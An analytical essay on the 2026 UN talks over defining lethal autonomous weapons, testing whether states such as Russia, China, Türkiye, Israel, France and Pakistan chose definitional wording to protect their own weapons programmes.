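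That risk is small for the 2024 understanding, because the two governments agree on its core and neither wanted to delegate a nuclear launch. It is much greater for conventional weapons, because both governments want more autonomy in them and mean different things by it. An undefined commitment on conventional weapons might still be worth having if it came with a date for settling the details. The September agreement set a date for the next exchange but no deadline for defining anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least put the Shenzhen commitment into one sentence that both governments publish.

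## How far self-interest explains the wording

Russia asked for a definition that left out munitions, and Türkiye defended an exclusion that would exempt many loitering munitions. Each country makes weapons that its wording would have exempted. This is only weak evidence that either chose its wording to protect a weapons programme, because a moderate definition exempts most existing weapons whatever the motive behind it.

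Suppose a government that wants to protect its arsenal has a 95 percent chance of proposing a definition that excludes its own weapons, and a government with some other motive has a 70 percent chance. An observer who thinks the two motives equally likely, and then sees a government propose such a definition, should raise the probability of self-interest from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why such a definition is weak evidence of self-interest when governments with other motives would often propose one too.

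### Four tests of motive

Four kinds of evidence would help to tell a protected programme from a coincidence:

- The proposed line runs around the state's own arsenal, leaving out what it has but covering similar weapons that it lacks.
- The line moves when the arsenal changes.
- The state refuses wording that is just as clear but would not protect it.
- The state's internal records give protection as the reason.

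An observer can learn more from a government's refusal of a clear alternative than from a match between its wording and its interests. If a self-interested government would refuse the alternative 60 percent of the time, and any other government only 10 percent, an observer who initially thought the government was 50 percent likely to be self-interested would raise that estimate to 86 percent after a refusal.

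The United States at first opposed the ban on blinding lasers negotiated in 1995, but became a leading supporter after adopting a national policy against using such weapons. Its position therefore seems to have followed a change in its own plans. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind permanently, and the American version won. This wording kept the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs outside the treaty. It also has an innocent explanation, since under the other version a soldier whose range-finder accidentally injured someone's eyes might have been accused of deliberate blinding.

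The table applies the tests to six other cases. "Not shown" means that the public evidence does not settle the point.

| Wording | Spares the state's own weapons | Moved with the arsenal | Refused a clear alternative | Motive on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American exemption for tear gas | Yes | Not shown | No, accepted a ban on use in war | Yes, in public |
| Cluster munitions exclusion for shells with sensors | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
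| China's five characteristics | Yes, and everyone else's | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Russia's exclusion of ordnance | Mostly | Possibly | No, accepted a text without it | Yes, in public |
| Türkiye's defence of the exclusion for chosen targets | Yes | Not shown | Arguable | Yes, in public |
| Israel's "designed to" | Not the Harpy | Not shown | No | Not shown |

No case passes all four tests. China's 2018 paper contains the best-known example of a self-serving definition, but the only evidence that it was self-serving is that the wording fits China's interests. The definition excluded every army's weapons, and China kept the same five characteristics in 2022.

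Russia said in 2018 that a definition based on functions would include weapons it wanted to keep. That statement is better evidence of self-interest than the narrowing of Russia's definition between 2018 and 2024, while its drone force grew. The earlier text was its defence ministry's general description of unmanned weapons, and the later one answered a United Nations request about lethal autonomous weapons, so the two may differ because they describe different things.

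Türkiye gave a similar reason for opposing a condition on timing, saying that loitering munitions would no longer qualify for the exclusion. Some analysts think the Kargu-2 acted fully autonomously in Libya, but its Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes this, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An exclusion that depends on who chose the target would help Türkiye because it could likewise deny that a weapon had acted autonomously in any particular attack. However, the alternative Türkiye opposed had real drafting faults, so its opposition is weaker evidence of self-interest than it would otherwise be.

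Israel is the clearest counterexample to the self-interest explanation, since its "designed to" wording would have covered the Israeli-made Harpy. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate also wanted the description to include systems for which a human selects only the characteristics of potential targets, as the Harpy's crew does.

Internal records are the hardest evidence to get. The minutes of closed meetings on the EU's AI Act come closest, but they don't show why France wanted a wide national security exemption, only that it did. Britain normally opens its government files after 20 years, and the United States automatically declassifies many of its own after 25, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s or later for internal papers on the 2026 text.

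### Reasons other than weapons

Russia and China argued that the definition should mention killing because the Group's mandate covers *lethal* weapons. A state with no weapons to protect could make the same argument. But France, Norway and Austria opposed the change under the same mandate, so although the mandate explains why delegations discussed whether to mention killing, it doesn't explain why they disagreed. Norway thought the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" already gave enough guidance.

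Governments also like international texts to match their own rules, which their lawyers already know how to apply. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, uses "can", which would help explain why the United States wanted that word back in the Geneva text. Consistency does not explain why the United States also asked for "with lethal force", because the Pentagon's directive applies to non-lethal force too.

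A government may also think its existing law is enough. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American law and treaty obligations already essentially require human responsibility for the use of force. Someone who believes this can think new restrictions are unnecessary without having a particular weapon in mind.

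Türkiye had a more specific legal objection. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, and one paragraph of the draft borrowed that treaty's rule on reviewing new weapons. Türkiye also feared that others would read "must" as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Its delegate said that a customary rule needs both consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires it, and doubted that most of the duties under discussion met this standard.

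States can reasonably worry that if they accept loose wording, an opponent will later use it against them. The Dutch research centre HCSS (2025) warns that new terms such as "unintended engagements" and "AI decision-making" may not fit established humanitarian and human rights law. But states that own weapons a vague text might restrict have the most to fear from it, so this worry often overlaps with self-interest.

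India's concern for civilian technology is easier to separate from its interest in its own weapons, because it proposed a separate paragraph on peaceful uses. Such a paragraph could protect a laboratory without excluding any weapon from the definition.

Some people who favour narrower definitions have no arsenal. The scholarly article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), for example, argues that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and misunderstand the law that requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants.

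Alliances explain little about states' positions on the definition. On 31 August 2026, 18 of NATO's 32 members joined Brazil's statement that the June text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The United States, Britain, Türkiye, Poland and the three Baltic states were among the 14 that did not. Both allies and rivals wanted, or would accept, a reference to killing or lethal force: the United States, Israel, South Korea, India, Russia and China.

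Alliances seem to matter more when states discuss whether rules should be binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules at the November conference (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). All five are American allies or close partners. They may have followed Washington, or they may have similar weapons and fears.

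### Surveys and counts of state positions

Arms exports offer a rough check on the role of military interests. Of the ten largest arms exporters from 2020 to 2024, four (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) joined Brazil's statement. Five others (the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea) wanted or would accept wording about killing or lethal force. The remaining exporter, Britain, did not join the statement but helped keep the wording broad by asking for the word "can".

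All six governments that favoured a narrow definition, including India, have large weapons programmes, but many governments with large programmes did not favour one. On this evidence, governments may rarely seek a narrow definition unless they have a programme to protect, but having such a programme does not always lead them to seek one. The sample is one day's debate, and exports measure the size of an arms industry rather than its work on autonomy.

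Ondřej Rosendorf's 2021 study of what predicts support for a ban also connects states' positions to military innovation. In a passage from the conclusion, reproduced on Altmetric, Rosendorf thought that if campaigners insisted on prohibition, an "asymmetry in preferences" would make it "exceedingly difficult" to include the most relevant countries, and named Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. All four were among the six states that favoured a reference to killing or lethal force in 2026. This overlap supports a link between military interests and positions, but a study of who supports a ban cannot show why a delegate prefers one phrase to another.

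Most systematic work records what governments say in public:

- PAX's *Convergence* (2019), by a Dutch peace organization, compared European positions by analysing statements from the Group's March 2019 meeting.
- PILAC's *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views*, from Harvard, gathered reports, statements and working papers, including the reports of CCW meetings from 2014 to 2019.
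- The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarized submissions from governments, including their definitions.

In March 2026, researchers from ACGO, a group at the University of Halle that studies arms control negotiations, gave delegations a questionnaire with fixed answers. They also observed the talks and spoke with delegates from Germany, Austria and the United States. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026) describes the method but reports no results. Fixed answers make positions easier to compare, but a delegate who would not admit a motive in a speech is unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire.

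Campaigners' counts mostly concern whether states want a legally binding treaty. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted far more states than the 39 parties in Brazil's statement. Those 98 states do not necessarily agree on a definition, since a government can want a binding treaty that covers very few weapons.

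States that vote similarly can also have opposite aims. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, attributes the Group's failure to adopt a substantive report in 2021 largely to opposition from Russia and a few others, particularly India and Cuba. Cuba's position in 2026 was very different from Russia's. Cuba wanted a binding ban and warned that no technical definition should legitimize weapons that replace human control over life and death. A dataset that recorded only who blocked the 2021 report would group the two countries together.

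Scholars disagree about how much a definition should settle before negotiations start. Horowitz called for defining autonomous weapons before changing policy, as Penn Political Science notes. In a 2016 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, he divided the subject into munitions, platforms such as aircraft, and operational systems that help plan and direct a battle. A government could accept limits on one of these groups while depending heavily on another. The argument against settling definitions first is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, so there may never be a clean category. Pakistan told the Group that no instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. States can exploit either view, whether they delay talks by insisting on a definition and rejecting each one proposed, or preserve loopholes by arguing that the definition can wait.

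### France, Pakistan and Ukraine

In August 2026, France said that the characterization should be broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve. If governments simply protected their programmes, France should have resisted the broad text, because it has self-guiding missiles and a large arms industry, and its own description ten years earlier was far narrower. Its delegate said France could accept a broad characterization because the paragraph did not determine which prohibitions would apply, and because a system would fall outside it if a human chose the target.

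Pakistan said much the same about obligations, noting that the paragraph by itself did not "prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation". Pakistan has armed drones, but it may also gain from a broad definition because its rival India owns loitering munitions. In May 2025 Pakistan reported shooting down Israeli-made Harops that India had launched. A year later it told the Group that munitions sent to search a wide area were the main reason for having the talks. Pakistan had called for a ban since 2013, so the attack cannot fully explain its position.

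Ukraine is a weaker example of a military power backing a broad text. It called the draft a "solid basis" for the outcome, but Russia also called it a "solid, robust foundation" that morning while asking to narrow paragraph 25. Ukraine did not join Brazil's statement. It said that human judgement and control were "not absolute", that the wording had to reflect realistic uses of autonomous weapons in war, and that an instrument would work only if states were ready to accept it. None of these positions would require a country defending itself with drones to give anything up.

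### Scope and strength

A state gives up little by accepting a broad definition if the obligations attached to it are weak. Suppose a country owns 40 automatic ship's guns and 200 radar-hunting munitions. The table shows what it would have to give up under weak obligations, which restate existing law, and under strong ones, which ban every weapon that meets the definition.

| | Weak obligations | Strong obligations |
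|---|---|---|
| **Broad scope** | Nothing, as under the 2026 characterization with rules that restate existing law | All 240 weapons, if a treaty banned everything the characterization covers |
| **Narrow scope** | Nothing, as under Russia's 2024 definition with no new restrictions | Nothing, as under China's proposed ban on weapons with all five characteristics |

The country would have to give up weapons only if a treaty combined a broad definition with strong obligations. It can therefore accept a broad definition in exchange for weak obligations, or strong obligations in exchange for a narrow definition. This could explain why France and Pakistan accepted a broad text, even if they cared about their weapons as much as Russia did. Norway and Chile also stressed that being covered by the description did not make a weapon illegal.

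The dispute over how strong the rules should be predates the 2026 text. According to FES, a German political foundation, many countries, including some developing the technology, broadly agreed by early 2023 to prohibit weapons without sufficient human control and regulate the rest. They still disagreed about whether the rules should be legally binding.

In September 2026 Russia joined the consensus on a description that does not exclude ordnance. In November it blocked formal negotiations for a week. The United States, which had also accepted the broad description, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reported that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had secured the broad description, but they softened their demands for rules in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

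The trade-off does not explain why delegations spent the first day of their last week arguing over "can" and "lethal force". If a broad definition with weak rules did them no harm, they had little reason to argue. Norway gave a likely reason when it warned that a ceiling, once set, is hard to change. Governments that expect stronger rules later may resist a broad definition now, even if it does not yet bind them.

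That makes the theory hard to disprove, because it fits both a state that accepts a broad definition while the rules are weak and a state that refuses one because stronger rules may follow. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) urged governments to be as transparent as possible about their views. This would help test the theory if governments said which definitions they would accept under each legal form.

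The experts' next report, due in 2028, may offer a better test of the self-interest explanation. If the trade-off drives states' positions, France and Pakistan should ask for more exclusions once binding limits look likely, and Russia should care less about the definition if the instrument stays voluntary. If France accepted a broad definition along with binding limits on weapons its own forces use, self-interest would explain its position poorly.
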